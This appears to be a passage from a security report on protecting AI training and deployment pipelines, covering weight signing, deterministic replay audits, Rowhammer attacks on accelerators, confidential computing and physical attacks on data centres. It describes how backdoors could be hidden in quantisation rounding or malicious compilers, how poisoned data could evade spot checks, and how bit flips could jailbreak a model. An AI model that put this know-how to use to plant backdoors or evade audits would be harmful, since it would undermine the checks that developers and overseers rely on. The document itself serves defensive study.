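Engineers often quantise a model before serving it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This can change the model's decisions. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses a request when the sum of three weights is above zero, and the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. The sum is 0.2, so the model refuses. Rounding to whole numbers changes the weights to 0, 0 and −1, which sum to −1, so the model complies.

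In general, if the model computes *s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ from its weights *w*ᵢ and inputs *x*ᵢ, rounding changes the result by

Δ*s* = Σ (round(*w*ᵢ) − *w*ᵢ) × *x*ᵢ

When a model that has not been tampered with is quantised, the rounding errors are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. An attacker who can influence training could try to choose weights whose rounding errors all shift the output in the same direction for certain inputs. The full-precision model would then pass every test, and the fault would appear only after quantisation.

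Two independent teams who quantise the same weights should get identical files, so comparing hashes will expose a compromised conversion program. This check will miss weights prepared so that quantising them produces a harmful model, because both honest teams will produce the same bad file. The only remedy is to test the quantised model itself, and to repeat the safety tests for every version deployed.

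#### Compilers, drivers and kernels

A compiler for AI models rewrites the model's sequence of operations so that it runs faster on a given chip. A malicious compiler could add an operation that checks for a trigger, and the weights file would still match its signed hash. The inference server also chooses among kernels, the small routines that do the arithmetic. Different kernels give slightly different results from the same weights, and driver updates also change the results slightly.

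A developer can feed the same inputs to the original and the compiled model and compare the outputs. Since the outputs differ slightly even without tampering, the test needs a tolerance, and an attacker can stay within it on every input that lacks the backdoor's trigger. Developers would do better to build the compiler from reviewed source on two separate systems, freeze the exact compiler, driver and server versions along with the weights, and run the safety tests on that combination. They would then have to repeat the tests after a driver update, which companies under pressure to patch quickly may be tempted to skip.

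Current methods cannot distinguish well-disguised sabotage in accepted source code from an honest mistake, and no one can review all the code in a training stack closely enough to try. Developers cannot check closed software such as CUDA by rebuilding it from source. No one can show that a compiled or quantised model behaves like the tested original on inputs the testers did not think of.

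## Verifying weights during and after a training run

Testing a quantised or compiled model only helps if engineers converted the right weights. They can easily confirm this for a finished checkpoint. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing models of any format and size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format.

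A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. An OMS signature file lists the hash of each file, and a single signature covers the whole list, so an attacker can't change even just the tokenizer unnoticed. Anyone can make a valid signature with their own key, so whoever checks the model must also specify whose signature they expect. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says model hubs such as NVIDIA's NGC catalogue are adopting it.

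Hashing is fast enough to use on every saved checkpoint. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Apple M3 computer took about 15 seconds to hash an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state. Together these take up about 96 gigabytes, so the computer hashed about 6.4 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a thousand machines that each held a thousandth of a 14-terabyte checkpoint could hash their shares in about two seconds, then combine the results in a hash tree.

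OpenSSF is also working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the aim as tamper-proof metadata records. A signature on such a record only shows who made the claims in it, so an auditor needs evidence from the training run to check whether those claims are true.

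### Replaying part of a run

During training, there is no approved hash to compare the weights with, because each step produces new weights. The only way to find out what they should be is to repeat the calculation.

Deterministic replay does this for part of the run, in three stages:

1. Before training, the developer records the hashes of the frozen dataset, the training code, the software versions and the starting weights, along with the random seeds. Somebody outside the training team keeps this record.
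2. During training, the software saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment of, say, 1,000 steps and logs its hash.
3. An auditor then chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, reruns the steps and compares the final hash with the log.

The order of these stages matters because a developer who recorded the code and seeds after training could adjust them to fit the weights, and an insider who knew in advance which segments the auditor would check could tamper with the others.

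The log also has to include every change engineers make during the run, such as lowering the learning rate or skipping a batch. Machines fail during long runs, and engineers may restart with a different number of accelerators, which in ordinary software can change the order of the data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Gensyn about a model that outsiders can audit step by step, solved this ordering problem. Its software first arranges the whole dataset in a single sequence that depends only on the seed and the list of files, then divides that sequence among however many machines are available.

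### Why honest runs differ

Replay only works if two honest runs give the same weights, which they normally don't. The previous section showed that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Many things affect that order, and using the same seed and code does not hold all of them constant.

One of these is the chip. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) computed 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 + (−65504) × 1 + 1 × 0.001, which equals 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 accelerator gave 0.0020, while its L40S gave 0.

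The order also depends on how engineers divide the work among accelerators. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit arithmetic and switched from one accelerator to four after 40 steps. From step 41, the training loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run on one accelerator, eventually by up to 4.2%. When they compared NVIDIA and AMD hardware, using each company's own routines, the losses differed from the start, by a median of 0.75% and at most 13.34% on web text. Low-precision formats like 4-bit make training cheaper but harder to replay. Moving a model from two accelerators to four changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens in 4-bit arithmetic as in the usual 16-bit format.

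Even a single machine can produce different results from the same computation. Some routines add numbers in whatever order the chip's parallel threads finish, and some software times several routines and uses the fastest. Donaghy and colleagues add that different chips generate different random numbers from the same seed, and that Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's do not by default.

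### The price of identical results

Making a run repeatable takes the least extra compute when the kind of hardware and the division of work stay the same. *DASH* (2026) reports that this is increasingly standard practice in industry, but that it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because *DASH* aims to speed up one compute-intensive part of training, the backward pass of attention, and the 2% figure comes from NVIDIA itself.

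An outside auditor who repeats a training run on different hardware may get slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has both the trainer and the auditor calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which usually removes these differences. The results can still differ when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

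With this method, three types of NVIDIA accelerator produced identical weights for an image model of 23 million parameters and a language model of 117 million. The method added 20–40% to the trainer's time, but the size of the logs is a bigger obstacle. The language model's logs took up about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, training on the 100-trillion-token corpus discussed earlier would produce about 4 exabytes (4 million terabytes) of logs, and a larger model would produce more per token. It may be possible to shrink the logs, because the auditor used only about 20 of the logged decisions per step.

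Donaghy and colleagues instead used Gensyn's library RepOps to make every chip add numbers in the same order. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 accelerators, and published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Gensyn says anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary computer. Its throughput figures imply that one H100 accelerator would take about 15 minutes per step, or about a day for the hundred steps between checkpoints. Gensyn plans to have many volunteers check different steps. But Rhyner and colleagues point out that the paper reports no replay on a different number of devices.

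The training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than it would have with ordinary optimised software. The 5.2 figure comes from the full cluster, where a slow network also slowed the ordinary software, so a frontier developer with a fast network might see a slowdown closer to 6.8 times. Arun and colleagues, also mostly at Gensyn, had earlier reported an overhead of only about 60% for RepOps on a small Llama model. The later comparison is probably a better guide because its baseline was heavily optimised.

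CertiSum is more promising because it removes the rounding and so doesn't need to fix the order. It expresses the numbers in each multiplication as integers *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ in common units, and checks that

Σ |*a*ₖ*b*ₖ| < 2²⁴

The accelerator's 32-bit format can represent every integer in that range exactly, so partial sums need no rounding and the order of addition doesn't affect the total. In the sample Rhyner and colleagues analysed, 99.2% of results needed no more precision than this. The software recalculates the exceptions exactly, and always uses slower exact routines for attention and most of the weight updates. Their model's weights and optimiser state were identical on NVIDIA and AMD chips and through four changes in how the work was divided. But these tests lasted 200 steps and used at most four accelerators.

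Badash and colleagues leave the training run unchanged and simulate the chip's arithmetic afterwards. They worked out how several NVIDIA accelerators round and group their sums, then wrote a program that gives the same results on an ordinary processor. It matched the hardware on all 100,000 random multiplications in their main test. This method would not slow training, but the program covers only matrix multiplication, not attention or communication between machines.

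| Method | What can differ in the replay | Largest training test | Reported cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Nothing | Not listed | 2% more time |
| Logged rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | Type of NVIDIA accelerator | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | 20–40% more time, plus large logs |
| RepOps, Donaghy and colleagues | Type of chip and, they say, number of devices | 1.6 billion parameters, full pre-training | 5.2–6.8 times as long |
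| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | Vendor and division of work | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | 11.8–60.5% more time at larger input sizes |
| Hawkeye, Badash and colleagues | Replay runs on an ordinary processor | None, only single multiplications | None |

For a training run that costs $200 million, about what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost, taking 2% longer would add about $4 million, taking 60% longer would add about $120 million, and taking 5.2 times as long would add about $840 million. A frontier developer could reasonably pay $4 million now to let its own staff replay segments of the run on its own cluster, but seems unlikely to pay $840 million.

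Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model's own answers become training data. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found a large gap between the probabilities the two programs compute. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that making generation repeatable lowered throughput by about 61.5% at first and by about 34% after further engineering. It also reports that developers have since extended the method to reinforcement learning.

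A developer could avoid regenerating the model's answers by logging them and replaying only the weight updates. The auditor would then have to trust that the model wrote the logged answers, but an insider could have inserted some. If the model used outside tools or websites, the developer has to log their responses anyway, because they may differ during the replay.

### Accepting an approximate match

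Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to verify training without requiring a rerun to produce identical results. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run. The verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, and accepts them if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

This tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary differences between chips, so a forger can make any change that fits within it. As a simplified example, suppose the verifier accepts an error of up to 0.002 in each weight per segment. An attacker who shifts a weight by 0.001 in the same direction in every segment passes each check, and after 200 segments has moved it by 0.2, unless the rest of training reverses some of the shift. The verifier is also less likely to choose a segment for checking if the shifts in it are small. Srivastava and colleagues cite three papers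 showing that people can forge such proofs or that the method fails in important cases. Proof-of-learning may still catch a contractor who skipped half the training, but it can't be relied on to catch someone planting a backdoor.

A later method, proof-of-training-data, tests whether each checkpoint has briefly memorised the data the trainer claims to have just used. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always memorise recent data. Donaghy and colleagues add that a backdoor needs so few documents that the test could miss them.

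Cryptographic proofs have neither weakness. The trainer produces a short mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program, and anyone can check it without trusting the trainer or repeating the work. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program, which would be $2 trillion for a $200 million run. Srivastava and colleagues describe a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters.

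### The odds of a spot check

Replaying a whole frontier run would cost about as much as the original, so an auditor can replay only a sample. Suppose the auditor replays each segment with probability *f*, choosing independently, and an attacker has altered *k* segments. If every replay is exact, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the auditor replays 1% of segments (*f* = 1%), the chance of catching at least one altered segment is 1% when one was altered, about 63% when 100 were, and about 95% when 300 were. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run.

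Spot checks therefore work well against persistent tampering. If a compromised library corrupts every update, the first replay with a clean copy will expose it. But spot checks are poor at catching brief attacks, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. An insider could fit the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used into a single 1,000-step segment, one document every four steps, and a 1% spot check would miss the attack 99 times out of 100. Even if a frontier model needed 2,500 documents, they might fit into ten segments, and the auditor would catch the attack about 10% of the time.

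The auditor can do somewhat better than purely random selection by always replaying the last few segments of the run, along with any in which engineers intervened by hand, and choosing the rest at random. Later training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, so an attacker has some reason to attack near the end of the run.

The training software can also log a hash of each batch it reads, for comparison with the frozen dataset. This adds very little overhead and covers every step. It would expose an insider who added documents to the data on its way to the accelerators, unless the insider also controlled the program that writes the log.

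### Catching a swap with linked hashes

An attacker may instead replace the weights between segments, for example while a checkpoint is in storage after a machine failure. The developer can catch this without any replay by recording the hash of the weights and optimiser state both at the start and at the end of each segment. In this example, with shortened and invented hashes, somebody changed the checkpoint between segments 42 and 43:

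| Segment | Hash at start | Hash at end |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5d02 | 7c1e |
| 42 | 7c1e | a930 |
| 43 | e6b8 | 1f47 |

Each log entry should also contain the hash of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. An intruder could hide the change by rewriting every entry from that one onwards, so the developer should regularly copy the latest entry to a system under another administrator.

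The hash chain detects a checkpoint swapped between one segment and the next. A change made during a segment leaves the chain intact, but replaying the segment detects it. The remaining weakness is the program that computes the hashes. If it runs on the same machines as the training software, an intruder there could make it report the expected hash, a930, at the start of segment 43 even if the checkpoint had been swapped. A separate machine should therefore read the stored checkpoint and compute its own hash before the run resumes.

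Hashing the weights at every step gives more detail than hashing only at checkpoints, but it can be slow. When Donaghy and colleagues did this, it added about 6 seconds per step and cut throughput by 22%. They attribute the delay to copying the weights off the accelerators before hashing, and expect to remove most of it by hashing on the accelerators. Hashing only at checkpoints adds very little overhead.

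### Which checkpoints to keep

Replay needs full checkpoints, which are large. A common setup uses 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. One checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model then takes 14 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint at every step of a million-step run would take 14 exabytes, while saving one every thousand steps would take 14 petabytes, or about 470 drives of 30 terabytes each. SHA-256 hashes for all million steps would take only 32 megabytes.

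So a developer could keep every hash it computes but only some of the checkpoints. If replay is exact, anyone can regenerate a missing checkpoint, such as the one at step 500,400, from the checkpoint at step 500,000. Arun and colleagues use this to find the exact step at which two runs diverged. They keep a few widely spaced checkpoints, rerun the segment where the hashes first differ while saving more often, and repeat. They estimate that this search repeats less than 1.1% of the run with 100 checkpoints and just under 6% with 20. For the trillion-parameter model, 100 checkpoints would take 1.4 petabytes.

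Keeping the checkpoint from every thousandth step until the audit is finished seems sensible, since 14 petabytes is a modest amount for a company that can train such a model. After that, the developer could keep only every ten-thousandth step, but it should also retain the checkpoints from before and after each restart, manual change and new stage of training. Investigators may later need these to find out when a hidden behaviour appeared. The developer should not assume that it can regenerate every deleted checkpoint, because unless replay works across different hardware, recovering one in five years will require the original type of accelerator, which the data centre may have scrapped.

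Each checkpoint kept for replay is another copy of the weights that could be stolen, and those from late in the run are nearly as valuable as the finished model. They need the same protection as the final weights, which makes outside audits harder to arrange. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

### What a matching replay leaves open

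An exact match shows that the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights, but not that the data and code were clean. If the frozen dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a faithful replay will reproduce both the backdoor and the hash. Replay therefore does not protect against this attack, which is the one Banerjee and Aarne worry about most.

An audit can show with certainty which documents a model learned from, but with an attack like Phantom Transfer, reading those documents may not reveal the resulting bias. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what an audit can do when they write that it lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model.

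Replay also repeats any sabotage in the software, so a planted bug that slows learning will be in the replay too. Using different software and chips for the replay helps, because an attacker would have to compromise both setups, and it could also expose a faulty or altered accelerator. With RepOps, however, the trainer and the auditor rely on the same library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A flaw in it could affect both equally.

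Replay is still useful because it limits where a backdoor could have come from. If an auditor replayed every segment with trustworthy software, anything hidden in the weights would have to come from the recorded inputs.

Current methods cannot check every segment of a frontier run with much less compute than rerunning it, and a 1% spot check will usually miss tampering confined to one segment. The largest tests of replay on different hardware described here covered a full pre-training run for a 1.6-billion-parameter model and 200 steps for an 8-billion-parameter model. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to repeat the work, but they require thousands of times too much compute to be practical. Neither replay nor proofs can detect poisoned data if the model was trained on it exactly as recorded.

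## Protecting accelerators, firmware and data centres

Replaying part of a run on different machines can show that an accelerator computed something wrongly, but not why, and it doesn't help if the machines are slow or switched off. So a developer also has to protect the hardware and the building. An attacker who can reach either can do a lot of damage without influencing what the model is trained on. One wrong bit in memory can ruin a model, and a cooling fault may be enough to delay a competitor.

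### Where hardware can change a calculation

Each accelerator sits in a server with several smaller computers. Firmware, the software stored inside a device, starts the accelerator and sets how fast it runs. Network cards carry weight adjustments between servers, and a management controller lets operators restart a server or reinstall its firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. Power and cooling equipment also has controllers, and chips slow themselves down when they get too hot.

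The table shows who could tamper with each layer. The entries are judgments about how such equipment usually works, not survey results.

| Layer | Who could tamper before delivery | Who could tamper afterwards | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | Designers, chip factories, packaging firms | Hardly anyone, except by swapping the part | Different results from another maker's chip |
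| Memory | Memory makers | Anyone who can run programs on the card or reach its circuit board | Error counts; hashes of the weights held in memory |
| Firmware | The vendor's build staff, distributors | Administrators, or an intruder who controls the host | Attestation, unless the part that does the measuring is compromised |
| Network cards | Vendors, distributors | Network administrators | Checksums that the servers compute, not the cards |
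| Management controllers | Server assemblers | Anyone who reaches the management network | Logs of restarts and updates kept on another system |
| Power and cooling | Equipment makers, installers | Facilities staff, maintenance contractors | Independent meters and thermometers |

Tampering before delivery is harder to arrange but harder to find. Inspecting the inside of a chip usually destroys it, so a buyer can examine only a few. If an attacker altered 20 accelerators out of 16,000 and the buyer inspected 100 at random, the chance of finding one would be about 12%. A buyer can make targeted tampering harder by not telling suppliers which cards will go to which project. The buyer can also overwrite all firmware on arrival with the vendor's signed release, although this doesn't help if the vendor's build system is compromised.

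After servers are delivered, security money is probably best spent on protecting their management controllers. These can change firmware on many servers at once, and few people need to use them. Putting the controllers on a separate network and requiring multi-party authorisation for firmware updates would block most of the easy attacks.

### One flipped bit

The experimental evidence is strongest for memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Rapidly rereading one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change their contents. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to touch. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an accelerator, NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card.

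Researchers found only eight bits they could flip in the four banks of memory they tested, but flipping one was enough to reduce the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to below 0.1%. For each model, they tried placing the weights in 50 different positions over a vulnerable bit and reported the largest drop in accuracy.

The reason is how computers store numbers. The models used a 16-bit format in which a weight is

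*w* = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

The flip changed the highest bit of *e* from 0 to 1, which adds 16 to *e* and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, far larger than the values it is added to. Two other flips changed bits in *m* and hardly affected accuracy.

Sabotage that makes a model get everything wrong is rather crude, because it is easy to notice. Subtler damage may be possible. Coalson and colleagues report jailbreaking language models with at most 25 chosen bit flips. Such changes would exist only in the accelerator's memory, so the stored weights file would still match its signed hash. To detect them, a developer would also have to hash the weights in memory.

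Even that could miss some attacks. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flipped bits to corrupt page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use, and took over the host computer. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the researchers as saying they also altered one instruction branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library while it was in memory. This cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% without changing the weights.

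#### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting memory was the recommended defence. It stores extra bits that let the hardware repair any single flipped bit in a small block and detect any two. It was turned off in the GPUHammer tests. Turning it on slows AI programs on the A6000 by 3–10%.

The defence held for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same card, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With that many, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Even with error correction on, the card suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made it unusable until somebody reset it. They also found one triple flip that the hardware "repaired" to a wrong value without reporting an uncorrectable error, and they used it to take control of the host. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the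 final stage took less than two minutes.

NVIDIA's response reached users through notices such as *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) from OSG, a consortium that pools research computing. NVIDIA recommends error correction together with an IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can access. It also advises watching for unusual errors and using data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

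According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues report that this holds for double flips, which gave them control only with the IOMMU off, but not for the triple flip. They found only one usable triple flip on that card, so an attacker might often not have one. They also warn that the corrected-error counter largely stops rising after a few thousand, so operators should set alarms well below that.

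None of this shows that anyone can flip bits in a frontier training cluster. The vulnerable cards are workstation models with GDDR6 memory, while server accelerators such as the A100 and H100 use HBM instead. The researchers found no flips on the two HBM cards they tested, the A100 and the A30, or on several newer GDDR6 cards. These negative results may not last, since better attack patterns raised the number of flips on the A6000 from a handful to thousands. An attacker also has to run programs on the target machine. Frontier developers rarely share training machines with strangers, but a malicious package could still get the attacker's program onto them.

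### What confidential computing protects

A developer that rents accelerators has to worry about the data centre's owner, who controls the host machine. Confidential computing is meant to reduce that dependence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on current hardware:

1. The main processor puts the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory. The owner's software does not have the keys, and can't read or alter the contents.
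2. The accelerator starts in a protected mode. The hardware encrypts traffic between processor and accelerator, and between accelerators.
3. The processor and the accelerator each sign a statement of what they loaded at launch.
4. The accelerator releases its session keys only after those statements pass a check.

The isolation should stop a dishonest administrator from editing weights in memory. It also means no other customer shares the accelerator, which rules out the kind of tampering between customers shown in GPUHammer. The attestation should expose a machine that started with the wrong firmware, but the signed statements describe the software at launch, so they may not reveal an intruder who exploits a flaw in that software later.

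*C8s* (2026), a design for running protected services, explains that the accelerator must be paired with a suitable main processor, which anchors trust in the whole attestation. An attacker who steals the processor's signing key can therefore undermine the accelerator's protection without breaking into the accelerator.

#### TEE.fail

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from servers with an attack called *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's and AMD's encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same place always looks the same, and the resulting patterns revealed the keys. SecurityWeek reports that these included attestation keys, which let an attacker run AI workloads without the hardware's protection while appearing to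 pass NVIDIA's checks.

The attack needs physical access and, according to SC Media, only cheap off-the-shelf electronics. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Designers of attestation systems also often exclude physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about a model, excludes attacks on memory wiring and physically swapped accelerators from its scope.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a developer with its own guarded building, where confidential computing still protects it from intruders who have only network access and from most administrators. It is much harder to accept for a developer that rents, because the party it distrusts owns the building. A thief could also use a stolen attestation key to forge attestations for machines elsewhere until somebody revokes the key. A customer can limit the damage by accepting attestations only from listed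 processors in racks that it has sealed and watches by camera, so that a thief would have to open one of those servers to get a usable key.

An attacker with physical access can also cut the power, overheat a rack or unplug a cable. Encryption doesn't prevent these attacks, and confidential computing can't keep the machine running.

### Errors that nobody caused

Published failure rates give a rough idea of how easily sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites published figures of one failure every three hours for a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, about the number Meta used for Llama 3. Accelerators and the links between them caused 30% of the failures, memory 17%, and software or networks 41%. The paper also cites a projection of one failure every 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 accelerators.

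Most of these failures stop the run, so engineers notice them. Silent data corruption is worse, because a chip gives a wrong answer and nothing reports an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) says it caused 1.4% of unexpected accelerator interruptions in the Llama 3 run. At one failure every three hours, that would be roughly one case every nine days:

3 hours / 0.014 ≈ 214 hours

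Google reported a similar rate of corruption when training Gemini, one case every week or two. Llama 3 is now an old model, and larger clusters presumably see more cases. These figures include only corruption that somebody eventually noticed.

About one in 1,000 of Meta's machines had the problem, according to another published figure. At that rate, a 16,384-accelerator cluster with eight accelerators per server would have about two affected servers out of 2,048.

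*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied this on real servers that had failed a cloud company's checks. Wrong values were generally rare, but some were wrong by large factors. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults into matrix multiplications instead. Some faults looked like harmless rounding noise, while others caused brief jumps in the loss or permanently changed the weights. Their detector repeats the latest training step when it finds a suspicious weight update, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It would probably miss a saboteur who keeps each error as small as ordinary noise.

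Checksums can catch smaller errors. To check a matrix product *C* = *AB*, the software adds up the columns of *A*, multiplies the result by *B*, and compares it with the column sums of *C*. For example:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| *A* | rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) |
| *B* | rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) |
| Correct *C* | rows (19, 22) and (43, 50) |
| Column sums of *A*, times *B* | (62, 72) |
| Column sums of the correct *C* | (62, 72) |
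| Column sums if a fault turns 50 into 54 | (62, 76) |

Checking the product of two large matrices takes far less arithmetic than computing it. The check has to allow for rounding differences, so it misses errors smaller than that tolerance. An attacker who controls the chip could also falsify the comparison, so a different processor should perform it.

### Telling sabotage from bad hardware

Suppose somebody secretly reduces a cluster's throughput by 5%. A run planned for 100 days then takes

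100 / 0.95 ≈ 105.3 days

On a $200 million run, the extra five days would cost about $10.5 million.

A loss of 5% should be easy to notice if it starts partway through. Assume that daily throughput varies randomly with a standard deviation *σ* of 3%, and that the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a loss of *δ*. The number of days of measurement it needs is roughly

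*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

For *δ* = 5% this gives about 3 days. For *δ* = 1% it gives 77 days, but a 1% loss delays the run by only one day. So a steady slowdown that is small enough to hide does little harm to a single run. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the normal speed. If the sabotage was there from the first day, the baseline is already slow, and engineers may conclude that the new cluster is just slower than expected. Timing the same job on a second cluster, with hardware from a different shipment, would help reveal the slowdown.

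Extra crashes are harder to detect. The figures above imply about eight failures a day, and the same paper estimates that recovery takes up 8–17% of training time, which works out to 14–31 minutes per failure. One more crash a day would waste another 1–2% of training time. Because failures occur at random, the developer would need about 70 days of records to reliably detect a rise from eight a day to nine.

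Detecting a fault doesn't show that anyone caused it deliberately. Engineers usually start by swapping hardware and firmware. If the fault follows a card to a different server, the card is probably the cause. If it disappears when they restore the old firmware, the new firmware is probably the cause. But both tests give the same result whether the bug was planted or accidental.

The most informative test is whether faults depend on something that shouldn't affect worn-out hardware, such as which project a job belongs to. The developer could alternate real training segments at random with decoys that put the same load on the same machines. If the hardware is merely bad, each fault is equally likely to hit either kind. The chance that at least *x* out of *n* faults hit the real segments is then

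*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *i* = *x* to *n*

If 17 of 20 faults hit real segments, *P* is about 0.13%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the pattern. At eight crashes a day, the developer could collect 20 faults in two and a half days and would lose only half of that time to decoys. If silent corruption occurs once every nine days, collecting 20 faults would take about six months, so the test is impractical for the faults that are hardest to notice.

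Even a very small *P* wouldn't prove malice, because something in the real data might trigger an ordinary software bug. A saboteur who slows every job equally will pass the test. Simulations of natural faults could provide a second clue. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* used three million simulator-hours to record which bits real defects tend to flip and how errors cluster among threads that run together. A pattern that defects almost never produce would be suspicious, although a well-informed attacker could copy a common one.

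### Attacks on buildings and power

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone landed near the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there, a claim on which AWS declined to comment.

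AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of being down on a given day, at least two would be down together on only about 0.03% of days. That calculation doesn't apply to a coordinated attack, because the failures are no longer independent. The zones in a region are also all within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), so distance offers little protection. AP adds that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders, not to defend against missiles.

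Much of the damage was indirect. The strikes disrupted power, fire suppression caused water damage, and the Bahrain zone went down because of a local power problem. An attacker may therefore not need to reach the accelerators if a substation outside the fence is easier to hit. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement may take more than a year, so spare transformers and cooling parts could shorten an outage more than spare accelerators would.

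Recovery has been slow. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the damaged sites were still offline more than six months later. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers' data is permanently lost. In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes the claim to Iranian state-linked media, so it needs independent confirmation.

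These were general cloud sites, and none of the reports mentions a frontier training run there. A training run would be harder to move than a website because it needs thousands of closely linked accelerators in one place. But copying the 14-terabyte checkpoint from the previous section to another continent at 10 gigabytes a second takes only about 23 minutes. A daily copy would limit the loss to a day's training plus the time needed to find another cluster, which could take months.

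### Do companies already have enough reason to protect availability?

For ordinary faults, Banerjee and Aarne seem right that lost revenue makes companies attend to outages. AWS had spare zones, power and network links long before the strikes, and AP described the disruption as localised and limited.

The argument is weaker for deliberate attacks. Companies plan for independent failures because those regularly cost them money. A delayed training run also doesn't reduce revenue on the day it happens, and a slowdown that goes unnoticed draws no complaints.

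Incentives can even work against security. Error correction slows cards, so it is often off by default, and the cloud provider from which Lin and colleagues rented cards did not let them turn it on. Google paid a $600 bounty for GPUBreach, according to Heise's *GPUBreach*, whereas serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000. Google may have judged correctly that the attack posed little danger to its own systems, but such a small bounty gives researchers little reason to look for similar attacks.

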